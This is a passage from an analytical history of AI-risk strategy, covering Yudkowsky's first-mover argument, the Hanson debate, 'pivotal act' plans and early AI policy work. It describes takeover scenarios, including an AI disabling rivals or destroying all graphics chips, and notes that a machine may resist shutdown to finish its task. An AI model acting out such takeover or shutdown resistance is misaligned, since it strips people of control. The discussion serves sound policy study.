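He applied the same scheme to technologies. Speeding up a good one is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one tends to require unanimity. He therefore classed slowing AI down as a plan that sometimes works and Joy's relinquishment as one that doesn't.

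Which kind of strategy is good enough depends on what AI can do. Yudkowsky described four possibilities.

| What AI is like | What people need to do |
|---|---|
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few hostile ones. | Make most AIs Friendly (majoritarian). |
| The first powerful AI cannot cause a global catastrophe by itself, and one Friendly AI plus human institutions can fend off any number of hostile ones. | Build one Friendly AI (local and easy). |
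| The first AI to pass some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is hostile, or protect humanity from all later AIs if it is Friendly. | Make the first one Friendly (local and very difficult). |
| One hostile AI can destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more. | Never build a hostile AI anywhere (unanimous and impossible). |

For the first case, Yudkowsky suggested that legislation could require researchers to report publicly how they keep their AIs Friendly, or could penalise researchers whose AIs cause damage. Such laws might be enough even though they would not prevent every mistake. California's requirement that developers publish safety frameworks is quite close to his first suggestion. He evidently did not think all AI law was absurd, but he thought a world in which it would be enough was unlikely.

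He compared the last case to dealing cards from a deck. Anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs.

### The first-mover effect

Yudkowsky expected the third case, which he called a first-mover effect, in which everyone's fate depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first reaches some key threshold of intelligence. For example, an AI might improve itself into a superintelligence within weeks, before any other project gets that far. One of two AIs in a close race might work out how proteins fold three days before the other, build molecular machines six hours ahead, and use them to disable its rival. Or the first AI to spread across the Internet might keep everyone else's AIs off it. Yudkowsky thought our own species had been a first mover. Chimpanzees are our very close evolutionary relatives, but humans reached the threshold slightly earlier and ended up with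 all the technology.

The effect depends on sharp jumps in intelligence, which he expected for several reasons. The distance between a dull person and Einstein looks large to us but is tiny on the scale of all possible minds. Our ancestors' abilities jumped even though the pressure of natural selection had been roughly steady. An AI that becomes competent enough might suddenly acquire much more hardware.

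His last reason was that self-improvement may work like a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements. The total that follows from one improvement is then

1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

and the process dies out. If each improvement leads to 1.0006 others, the sum has no limit. A very small difference in ability could therefore separate an AI that gets somewhat better from one that keeps getting better until it runs out of hardware. But the sum assumes that the ratio stays the same. If good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, the ratio will fall below 1 and growth will stop by itself.

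Yudkowsky wrote that he had no confirmed theory from which to calculate the odds of jumps in AI intelligence, but he thought they were more likely than not. A first-mover effect would make the problem local, because someone would have to get Friendly AI right only once and in one place. It would also make the problem extremely hard, because they would have to succeed on the first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

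He also argued, for those less sure about jumps, that an AI designed to stay Friendly through a sudden jump should stay Friendly without one, just as a bridge built for trucks will carry a car. If no jump came, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly, and the technical work would still be useful.

This argument is good for engineering but not for politics. By Yudkowsky's own account, majoritarian strategies take decades, so people who wait to see whether AI advances suddenly before they start building a movement will start decades late. Anyone who gave slow growth even a one-in-five chance should have wanted somebody to begin the political work in 2008. The Singularity Institute, which was small and had technical interests, did not have to do that work itself, but nothing in the chapter shows that it should have been left undone.

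Yudkowsky also wrote that whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe is a fact about AI, which people can no more decide than they can decide the speed of light. That is only partly true. The damage a given program can do is a technical fact, but a defector also needs computers, money and staff, and laws can affect who gets them.

Yudkowsky's comparison about money has a similar weakness, because it compares a project's budget, a hundred million dollars, with a project's result, a political change. The money would pay for a team, which might fail at what he called a challenge of "extreme difficulty". It would be fairer to compare the team's chance of building a Friendly AI before anyone else builds a hostile one with what the same money could achieve in politics. The political change also does not have to be global to be useful. Yudkowsky's definition of a majoritarian strategy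 includes a majority in one country's legislature, and if most of the leading projects are in that country, its laws will cover them.

### Ten projects or a hundred

Yudkowsky's card metaphor can be turned into a calculation. Suppose each AI project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, and no AI can stop later projects. The chance that *n* projects cause no catastrophe is 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>:

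- With 10 projects, it is 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82%.
- With 100 projects, it is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%.

A law that allowed only ten of the hundred projects to go ahead would raise humanity's chances from 13% to 82%, without making any single project safer.

Now suppose there is no such law, but a careful team enters the race. It has the same 2% risk, and if it finishes first, its AI will stop everybody else. If it loses, all hundred projects go ahead. When the team's chance of winning is *w*, humanity's chance of survival is

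0.98*w* + 0.13(1 − *w*)

*w* has to be about 81% to match the 82% that the law would achieve. Very few teams could claim an 81% chance of beating ninety-nine rivals. The law would also help the team, because beating nine rivals is much easier. So the danger that makes people want to win is an equally good reason to limit the number of competitors.

The result depends on the 2%, which is only an illustration. If each project had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, ten projects would leave humanity a 0.1% chance of avoiding one, and a limit of ten would be nearly worthless. Yudkowsky thought that researchers with shallow insights would produce a hostile AI by default, so he would have put the risk of a careless project much higher than 2%. The result also assumes that the projects' risks are independent. If every project uses the same method and the method has a hidden flaw, one project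 is about as dangerous as a hundred.

A limit on the number of projects also only delays a catastrophe. If each project has a 2% chance of causing one, the first catastrophe takes fifty projects on average, which means half a year if a hundred run each year and five years if ten do. But five years is a lot of time for people trying to solve a technical problem.

### Two objectors at the 2007 summit

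Two speakers at the 2007 Singularity Summit did not want to leave the future to a few technicians. One of them, the futurist Jamais Cascio, argued that software always carries the biases of the people who make it. In the text of his speech, published by IEET (Hughes's institute), he warned that talk of "friendly AI" would mean nothing if only the few hundred people in the room decided what it meant. He wanted an open and democratic singularity, and his preferred method was to "open source" it so that millions of collaborators could look for flaws in the code and make it reflect more people's interests.

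In *Applause Lights*, Yudkowsky described questioning a speaker who had called for democratic, multinational development of AI. He did not name the speaker, but it was almost certainly Cascio. Hughes mentioned in his own talk at the summit that someone had challenged "Jamais", who cited the Human Genome Project in reply, and the speaker in Yudkowsky's post gives the same answer.

Yudkowsky asked the speaker to compare two scenarios. In the first, a group of democratic republics develops AI together, and after much politicking some interest groups have unusual influence while others lose out. In the second, rebel nerds build an AI in their basement and tell it to poll everyone in the world, delivering phones to people who have none, and do whatever the majority wants. Yudkowsky asked which was more democratic and whether the speaker would feel safe with either. The speaker replied that the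 first sounded like an editorial in *Reason* magazine and the second like a Hollywood plot. When Yudkowsky asked what he had in mind, he suggested something like the Human Genome Project. Asked how interest groups would settle their conflicts there, he said he didn't know.

Yudkowsky concluded that "democratic" had been an applause light, a word used to prompt applause. He wrote that the substance of a democracy is the specific mechanism that settles policy disputes, such as a popular vote, a legislature or even an AI that responds to voters. A speaker who has no mechanism in mind has not proposed anything. His test was to reverse the statement. Nobody would say that we *shouldn't* balance the risks and opportunities of AI, so saying that we should conveys little unless details follow.

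Yudkowsky's criticism is fair as far as it goes, and resembles his challenge to Hibbard in 2003. But Cascio had acknowledged the gap. He told the audience that they might not yet know how to democratise the singularity, and that they should work at least as hard on finding out as on the singularity itself. His open-source proposal was also quite specific. Yudkowsky's objection to it would be that it gives dangerous software to everyone, which is safe only if nobody misuses it or if defenders always keep up. Cascio expected defenders to keep up, and cited the global response to the SARS epidemic as a case where open information had helped.

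Yudkowsky's question is also a problem for his own side. The nerds in the basement do have a mechanism, but they chose it themselves. Nobody outside the basement can check that the AI will count the votes, so the world would have to trust the team to build it properly.

Hughes was ruder in *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), the transcript of his talk. He agreed that AI as capable as people was likely and dangerous, and called the Friendly AI project a good one, but he objected to the "magical thinking" that "three guys in their shorts" in a computer lab would solve all the world's problems. He compared AI to nuclear war, arguing that it isn't apocalyptic to worry about nuclear war and then work on arms control, diplomacy and international policing. In his view, people who expect a catastrophe or a paradise and want to go ahead at full speed anyway are behaving more like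 members of a religious movement.

Hughes also gave more details than Cascio. That week, a network of perhaps two million computers infected with the Storm Worm had been attacking researchers who tried to study it. Hughes wanted people worried about AI to join the discussion of computer security, where he had found hardly anyone thinking about future AI. As evidence that governments already restricted dangerous computing, he cited the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, in which about 40 countries agreed to control trade in weapons and sensitive technology, including some software and supercomputers. He suggested that people might need a licence for powerful AI, as they do for a car, and that some kinds of AI might have to be banned.

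Hughes knew that believers in a hard takeoff would roll their eyes and say that an AI could become a god in 3.5 seconds. He answered, "Well, okay, maybe", and said that people should then talk about how to prevent it, but he did not explain how they could. He conceded that an international police force for AI would probably need AI of its own, and that people might be unable to control anything strong enough for the job. His talk does not refute the first-mover effect, but it shows that someone who took AI seriously could come to the same summit with a list of agencies and agreements to approach, when the institute was approaching none.

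### Hanson's case against a local takeoff

Robin Hanson disputed the idea that a small team would decide the outcome. He debated Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both expected intelligent machines to make the economy grow much faster. Yudkowsky thought one AI might quickly get far ahead of everyone else, but Hanson expected many AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together, with no single project able to do all the work.

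Hanson reasoned from the history of other technologies, as the quotations in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* show. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of makers and users, and that powerful new ideas about the overall design are rare. New technologies also begin in many different forms and then converge. Once designs are alike, an improvement to one is easy to use in another, so nobody stays far ahead for long. Hanson also thought that an AI would need an enormous amount of knowledge that people had accumulated over history. He argued that if someone improved the brains of a few people and left those people alone in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them.

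Yudkowsky thought that about ten insights, or perhaps one or two important ones, might separate the AI of the time from something superhuman. The AI designs he saw at conferences differed so much that he could hardly imagine transferring knowledge between them, so he expected each project's improvements to stay with that project. He thought humans beat other animals because of how human brains are designed, even though other animals have existed for millions of years longer.

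The review of their predictions, written 15 years after the debate began, puts Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand, which Hanson had found promising. He was also right that AI would probably arrive before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer. Hanson was right about sharing and mostly right about computing power. The evidence is mixed on how much AI needs human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017, learned to play Go better than anyone without studying human games, but language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

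Whether a small team can outrun an industry depends mostly on computing power and on how widely ideas are shared. Much of modern AI dates from AlexNet, an image-recognition program of 2012. It ran on graphics chips, which let its three creators train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. In 2017, eight people at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky was therefore right that a very small group can have a decisive idea. But the eight published theirs and all their competitors used it, as Hanson would have predicted.

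Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be copies of human brains. Scott Alexander remarked in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that this now looks less likely, which makes Hanson's position less relevant. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the case for gradual change with a 2018 essay. Byrnes, on the other side, still expects something like the basement scenario, because he thinks a different kind of AI will replace language models and need far less computing power. Nobody can rule that out, but it would be a bad idea to assume it after more than a decade in which the best systems have needed more and more computers.

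The debate also raised the practical problem of keeping the project secret. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, a 2008 list of his positions, Yudkowsky wrote that a takeoff lasting two years would be fast enough for his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a secret for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. Even a small team would have internal politics, and a later commenter asked what the team would do if one member threatened to go public unless the others changed the AI's values.

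### The 2013 conversation

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three outsiders who had doubts about their strategy. Holden Karnofsky co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt was a computer science graduate student at Stanford, and Dario Amodei was a biophysics researcher there. Amodei now heads the AI company Anthropic and in 2026 called for laws to slow the most advanced AI. MIRI (2014) published a summary of the disagreements that all five had approved, along with a 62-page transcript that they had edited and partly paraphrased.

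At the start of the transcript (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the Friendly AI problem and that he didn't expect this to change. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". He no longer insisted that MIRI do the work itself. Another project could do it, so long as its members worried about safety far more than any existing AI project did and had designed for it from the ground up. He had little hope of handing results to a careless project 30 years later, just before it destroyed the world.

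Karnofsky thought the problem was much too hard for Yudkowsky "and his like self-crafted team" and needed a large, decentralised academic field, something like string theory. Muehlhauser agreed that people could reasonably ask how a nonprofit would build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built an ordinary one. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't really think in those terms, and that he saw a problem and tried to direct resources at it.

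He objected to the academic plan because he could not picture a world in which everybody knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known, five years earlier, how to build an unfriendly one. Muehlhauser added that working in public might be dangerous, since knowledge of how to make AI Friendly could also help people make AI. This is a real difficulty for any open field, and it gives a small, secretive team an advantage unrelated to its talent, but it doesn't make such a team more likely to succeed. Karnofsky pointed out that people had sometimes agreed not to use a dangerous technology until they were ready, often after a government took control of it.

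That led to an argument about whether governments could understand AI risk at all. Yudkowsky brought up the physicist Leo Szilard, who got Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt about nuclear chain reactions. Roosevelt paid attention, but Yudkowsky doubted that a president would today. Amodei replied that the geneticist George Church had more or less done the same thing with President Obama and got $100 million. Yudkowsky said Church must have done a lot more than write a letter. Karnofsky thought it isn't that hard to get powerful people's support once you tell them that a technology could affect national security.

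Yudkowsky ranked dangers by how easy they are to explain. Asteroids are easiest, followed by global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and finally AI. He thought governments could follow the explanations about as far as engineered viruses, and that AI was "just beyond them". If well-known AI researchers said the country needed AI to fight terrorists, he could imagine a $100 million project, but he wasn't sure anyone could explain Friendliness to politicians. Amodei answered that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. In the summary, Karnofsky and Amodei think it is relatively easy to get people to do something useful about safety, while Yudkowsky thinks it is hard.

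Much of Yudkowsky's pessimism about governments came from how he expected AI to develop. He had said earlier that he would be much more optimistic about civilisation if he expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat bigger than the last, that people could plot on neat charts. But he expected civilisation to face the kind of problem that comes after a hard takeoff only after one had happened. Someone who expected slower progress could share his view of politicians and still expect them to learn in time.

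MIRI's critics were not asking it to lobby either. When Karnofsky gave up on the small team, he turned first to universities. He thought the best path was to convince AI researchers that the danger was real, get them to be careful, and get some of them to work on it.

### Planning for one decisive act

By the early 2020s, people at MIRI were describing their strategy in terms of a "pivotal act", one decisive action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky's usual example was having an AI destroy all the world's graphics chips. He used it to show how drastic an adequate act would have to be, though he did not recommend this exact one.

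In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, argued that plans for one group to shut down other AI developers by force do harm long before anyone can carry them out. Developers who learn of such a plan have a reason to hurry, hide their work and refuse to cooperate on safety, and governments have a reason to treat the group as a threat. Critch also thought that even if somebody has to stop dangerous projects, as defenders of these plans usually argue, it doesn't follow that one private group has to do it. AI developers could produce evidence of the danger and tools for detecting it, and leave enforcement to institutions that the public has some reason to trust.

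Hanson had anticipated part of this. When Yudkowsky listed his positions in 2008, he stressed that the builders of a Friendly AI would give it humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, not their personal values. Hanson replied that this was still the builders' choice, and that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as "an act of war against them". Yudkowsky compared himself to someone who divides a pie into equal shares, and argued that this is surely not as bad as taking the whole pie. But people who have no say in the division may object even if the shares are fair, especially if they cannot check that they are.

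The main reply to Critch is that nothing less than a pivotal act will work. In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that if one project builds a safe AI and then does nothing drastic, another project will build an unsafe one soon afterwards. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, doubted that governments would prevent this, noting that they had done little to restrict risky research on viruses even after COVID-19. This is decent evidence about governments, but it does not answer Critch's first point, because a plan for a pivotal act can make everyone more reckless whether or not governments are competent. If the group never gets far enough ahead to act, the plan will have made others more reckless without any benefit.

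### Who builds frontier AI

Yudkowsky was right that a hundred million dollars would be easier to get than a global treaty. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, soon after Amodei and several colleagues founded it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also given money to MIRI, led the round.

However, developing advanced AI took far more money than the 2008 chapter implied. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training a single model, GPT-4, had cost more than $100 million. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years, 5,000 times the $100 million in Yudkowsky's comparison with changing the world's politics. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest publicly available models in 2026, each employ thousands of people. Hibbard's forecast that wealthy organisations would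 own the most powerful AIs was much more accurate.

The best counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a staff in the hundreds. It reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, and the model was close to the best in the world. But the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek could build on years of published work by larger companies. Its example shows that a fairly small group can catch up cheaply, which makes it harder to limit the number of capable projects and harder for any small group to get far ahead and stay there.

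None of this refutes the first-mover effect. No AI has yet passed the kind of threshold Yudkowsky meant, and one company may still gain a large lead over the others if its AIs take over its research. A few executives and engineers might then decide much of the outcome, as he expected. But they would need outside investors and enormous data centres, so a local takeoff of that kind would not be hidden.

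## What was done about AI policy before 2022

People worried about advanced AI dealt with governments more often than one would expect from MIRI's plans. They briefed diplomats, answered official requests for comments and eventually built research centres to advise officials, but they very rarely asked for legislation.

The table lists the main efforts up to the end of 2021. "Ally" means a person or organisation outside the early community that shared its worries and some of its people or donors.

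| Date | What happened | Early community? | Request to a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2003 | SL4 members discuss testimony to a committee on which Congressman Brad Sherman sat | Yes | None known |
| May 2003 | Hibbard drafts a rule for powerful learning machines | A critic on its mailing list | Licensing and inspection, once machines showed real intelligence |
| April 2013 | Charities launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | No | A treaty banning fully autonomous weapons |
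| 2013 | Chris Hallquist asks on LessWrong what to lobby for | Yes | None |
| 2013 | Sotala and Yampolskiy survey responses to AI risk | Yes | None, though they favour regulation |
| January 2015 | The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes an open letter on AI research | Ally | None |
| July 2015 | FLI publishes a letter on autonomous weapons | Ally | A ban |
| 2016 | MIRI and Hibbard answer a White House request for comments | Yes | Attention to safety (MIRI) and openness (Hibbard) |
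| January 2017 | FLI publishes the Asilomar principles | Ally | None |
| February 2017 | Oxford researchers report to Finland's foreign ministry | Ally | Three requests, none specific to AI |
| July 2017 | Elon Musk addresses American state governors | Ally | An agency to study AI and then regulate it |
| 2018 | OpenAI staff testify to Congress | Ally | Attention to ethics, jobs and the measurement of AI |
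| August 2018 | Allan Dafoe publishes a research agenda | Ally | None |
| January 2019 | Georgetown University opens a centre on technology and security | Ally | Advice on many decisions |
| August 2021 | FLI comments on the European Union's draft AI Act | Ally | Rules for general-purpose AI |

Only Hibbard, Musk and, in 2021, FLI asked for binding rules on AI in general, and none of them spoke for MIRI or LessWrong.

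### A congressman asks about superhuman AI

On 9 April 2003, the science committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on a bill to fund nanotechnology research. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the committee, asked the four witnesses when artificial intelligence would surpass human intelligence. According to the committee's summary, *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), they answered in 25 to 45 years, or between 2028 and 2048. One witness, the political scientist Langdon Winner, said he hoped it would never happen.

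SL4's readers would have known two of the other witnesses. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later served as a director of the Singularity Institute, told the committee that attempts to relinquish nanotechnology would just push it underground. He said people had built an "immune system" against computer viruses without regulation, and he expected something similar to work against self-replicating machines. Christine Peterson, co-founder of the Foresight Institute, said that draft safety rules already existed and that an open international effort could prevent abuse. Winner wanted panels of ordinary citizens to study the technology and help decide its future.

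This was probably the testimony that SL4 discussed that spring. Hibbard mentioned the discussion in one sentence of his critique, as evidence that people working toward the singularity might resist regulation because it interfered with their research. Later that month, Hibbard wrote in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) that the institute and most members of the list favoured allowing AI without regulation. He was arguing with them at the time and had not polled them, but his description fits what Yudkowsky had published.

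SpaceNews reported that Sherman also amended the bill so that research on ethical concerns would include "the implications of possible development of non-human intelligence". The act that President George W. Bush signed in December 2003 lists, among the concerns to address, the use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The people most worried about superhuman AI apparently did not help get this language into the law.

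Sherman (2007), who had chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear nonproliferation, called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence "more explosive than even the spread of nuclear weapons" in *Engineered Intelligence*, a speech he updated in 2013. He expected computers to help design more intelligent computers in a "positive feedback loop". He also argued that a malevolent computer in a box could still do harm, because somebody would sell it hands in return for a good stock tip.

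Sherman had urged the military research agency DARPA to develop computers that were very useful but lacked self-awareness, or at least "ambition", by which he meant a survival instinct combined with a desire to affect the world. This was a rough version of the Friendly AI problem. It was incomplete, because a machine with no survival instinct may still resist being switched off if that would prevent it from finishing its task. Still, few politicians had even considered what goals such a machine would have.

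Sherman disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about speed. He thought AI would arrive gradually, with benefits long before the problems, and feared that people would waste the decades they had to think about it. In 2019 he gave the House science committee a statement with the same title and opening (Sherman 2019). Years later, at another hearing, he held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Someone worried about AI risk then asked how he could have been in Congress the whole time without their hearing of him. Several organisations had contacted his office by then, but only in recent years.

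### A question and a survey

In a 2006 email responding to Hibbard, Hughes agreed that people discussing superintelligence had given too little attention to regulation. In 2013 Chris Hallquist, a LessWrong contributor, asked the site's members what they should lobby for. Yudkowsky had asked Hibbard almost the same question in 2003, as a challenge to an opponent. Ten years later the community still had no agreed answer, even for members willing to lobby.

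In the same year, 2013, Kaj Sotala, a researcher associated with MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, produced the fullest list of options in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, which MIRI published as a technical report. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. They sorted the proposals they found into three groups: actions by society, external constraints on an AI (such as confining it), and designs that would make an AI safe from within.

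Proposals for regulating AI included review boards that would approve or reject research, government support for safe AI, and international surveillance to catch secret projects. John McGinnis, a law professor, argued in 2010 that governments could not enforce limits on AI and should instead fund safe AI, with panels of scientists choosing the projects. Someone who distrusted regulators could support McGinnis's plan because it would let officials fund research without giving them power to forbid it.

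Sotala and Yampolskiy saw great difficulties with regulation, including countries that would not cooperate and small groups that could hide. They still generally favoured it, though they were unsure which kind would work. They pointed out that countries had successfully regulated many other technologies, and that an arms race to build AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They rejected relinquishment because they knew of no comparably general technology that humanity had given up for good.

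This was a long way from Yudkowsky's minus sign of 2001, but it was still a survey. It described what other people had suggested and what was wrong with each suggestion, and did not include a bill that a legislator could introduce.

### Oxford, FLI and the White House

The Future of Humanity Institute had better access to officials. In 2014, its researchers Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord contributed a chapter on existential risk from new technologies to the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. Bostrom spoke about AI at a United Nations event in October 2015. Both the chapter and the talk were mostly explanatory.

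Finland's foreign ministry paid for a 2017 report, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, that came closer to advocacy. In it, the Global Priorities Project, a small group that worked with the institute, recommended international rules for research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), exercises to prepare for engineered pandemics, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk in general. The report discussed AI as one of the risks but made no recommendation specific to it.

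FLI was more public. Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and several others founded it in 2014, and in January 2015 it organised an open letter on AI. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard's annotated list of his own and other people's work, describes the letter as advocating research on making AI robust and beneficial in addition to the usual research on making it more capable. Stephen Hawking, Musk and many leading AI researchers signed it. The early community had never had support like that, and FLI probably got it partly because signing committed nobody to slow down.

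Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants. The largest, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre to study AI strategy and policy. Most of the rest paid for technical work.

Six months later FLI published another letter, in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. FLI was therefore willing to ask governments to prohibit a kind of weapon, but in 2015 it did not ask them for any limit on the superintelligence that worried its founders.

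FLI drew up the 23 Asilomar principles at a conference in California in January 2017, following the pattern of the first letter. One principle calls for healthy exchange between AI researchers and policymakers, another for developers to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and a third for strict safety and control measures on AI that can improve itself. None specifies who should impose the measures or check them. Hibbard wanted the principles to call for openness about the purpose and methods of advanced systems as well. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 with a resolution that required nothing of developers.

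In 2016 the White House science office invited public comments on AI, including its safety and control. Nate Soares replied for MIRI with an explanation of the alignment problem, and Hibbard, by then a MIRI research associate, sent a comment on transparency. The government's report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". Officials had considered these concerns but thought AI of that kind was at least decades away. Hibbard complained that they had underestimated it.

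### Musk's appeal and OpenAI's testimony

Musk went further than the organisations he funded. In 2014 he said he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight of AI. In July 2017 he told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation and a rare case in which governments should regulate before the harm occurred. He wanted an agency that would first learn about AI and then write rules.

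Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office removing regulations. He was surprised that Musk wanted rules before anybody knew what they would be dealing with. Musk's plan partly addressed this objection, because the agency he proposed would have studied the subject first. But Musk did not name a rule that any of the governors he was speaking to could adopt.

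In July 2017, Elon Musk urged US governors to regulate AI. This was probably the most prominent request for AI regulation before 2022, and many AI researchers disliked it. A week later, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called talk of AI doomsday "pretty irresponsible."

OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded in 2015, took a milder line with Congress. Clark (2018), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a House subcommittee that he would concentrate on ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI. Measurement matters because officials cannot write sensible rules for an AI system without knowing what it can do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, appeared before the House Science Committee that summer.

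### What the largest funder paid for

Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of this work from 2015 onward. It is a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013, ran it. Luke Muehlhauser joined after leaving MIRI in 2015, and in December 2020 he explained its choices in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*.

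Muehlhauser listed 37 grants the organisation made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, by which he meant company policies and social norms as well as laws. He guessed that 22 of them had gone almost entirely to AI governance. Fourteen of those 22 dated from 2020, so most were very recent when he listed them.

The grants varied enormously in size:

- Georgetown University received $55 million over five years, in 2019, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).
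- OpenAI received $30 million in 2017. Muehlhauser guessed that between 35% and 90% of this supported governance.
- FLI received about $1.2 million in 2015, mostly for technical research.
- Two law professors at the University of California, Los Angeles received about $1.5 million in 2017.
- Yale University received about $300,000 in 2017 for Allan Dafoe's work.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, received about $200,000 in 2016.

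Robin Hanson also received a grant to study what an economy with advanced AI might look like. Most of the other recipients were universities and think tanks. No group on the list existed mainly to campaign for laws against AI catastrophe.

### Why research came first

Muehlhauser's main reason was that he did not know which policies would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or might increase it by giving the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make the world richer and politics less hostile, or might leave too little time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty" because he was unsure whether reaching a goal would have a positive or negative effect.

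He illustrated the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or $25,000 per unit. The other has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

or $50,000 per unit. The riskier grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it is only half as good a use of money. Open Philanthropy tried to fund only projects with a very high expected return, so it often passed over goals like this.

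The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on both successes being worth the same. If success with the riskier grant were worth 150 units instead of 100, the two grants would be equally good. A law can affect every developer in a country, so a successful campaign for a good one might well be worth more than a successful research project.

Research can also backfire. Muehlhauser wrote that he had encountered sign uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether work does more good than harm, more often in AI governance than in technical alignment work. He admitted that this uncertainty remained even for the governance work he thought had helped. For example, Open Philanthropy funded advice to governments on technological competition between great powers, which might help them avoid a dangerous race or persuade them that they were in one.

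Muehlhauser did not reject advocacy altogether. Open Philanthropy funded both research and advocacy for goals it had come to think were good. His example of such a goal was better methods for making sure that advanced AI systems work as intended. Open Philanthropy gave about $540,000 to WestExec, a consulting firm run by former American officials, for a report on how the Pentagon should test machine learning systems. But Muehlhauser had no concrete list of good goals, because his expectations about what would help were still changing a great deal.

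Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, published after Open Philanthropy took that name, gives the same account of the early years. Because the organisation was uncertain, it supported academic research, new institutions to investigate policy responses, and training for people who might work on AI. It funded many grantees who disagreed with one another about the dangers and the remedies, and considered this a strength. This was a reasonable way to explore a subject, but grantees with such different views were unlikely to unite behind one bill.

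### The model of Nunn and Lugar

The case that inspired Muehlhauser was about the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. The country had more than 27,000 of them when it was breaking up in 1991, and many people feared that some would reach terrorists or hostile states. Two American foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, paid for a task force on the problem. One of its members, Ash Carter, presented a report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged. Nunn later said that he and Lugar built a consensus in the Senate within three or four weeks.

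Carter then helped the senators' staff draft the law. The programme it created had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Muehlhauser cautioned that AI is a different problem and that he was not calling for urgent arms control.

The story is a good argument for paying experts before a crisis, but the experts did not act alone. When Carter briefed the senators, he found that they and their staff were already working on a similar plan. The danger was also obvious to everyone in Washington. In 2020, there was no AI emergency like the Soviet collapse, and Sherman, who had been warning about AI for over a decade, had far less influence in Congress than Nunn had.

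### Researchers and insiders

By 2018 policy research was no longer very scarce. That year Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who led the governance programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*. He divided the field into the technical landscape (what AI may be able to do, and when), AI politics (how countries, companies and others will compete or cooperate), and ideal governance (what institutions people should want if they could cooperate). Under each heading he listed questions for other researchers to answer.

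Dafoe's research agenda helped turn concern about AI risk into an academic subject. It also shows how much was still unknown. For example, Dafoe asked how countries might verify an agreement on AI, which anyone drafting a treaty would need to know.

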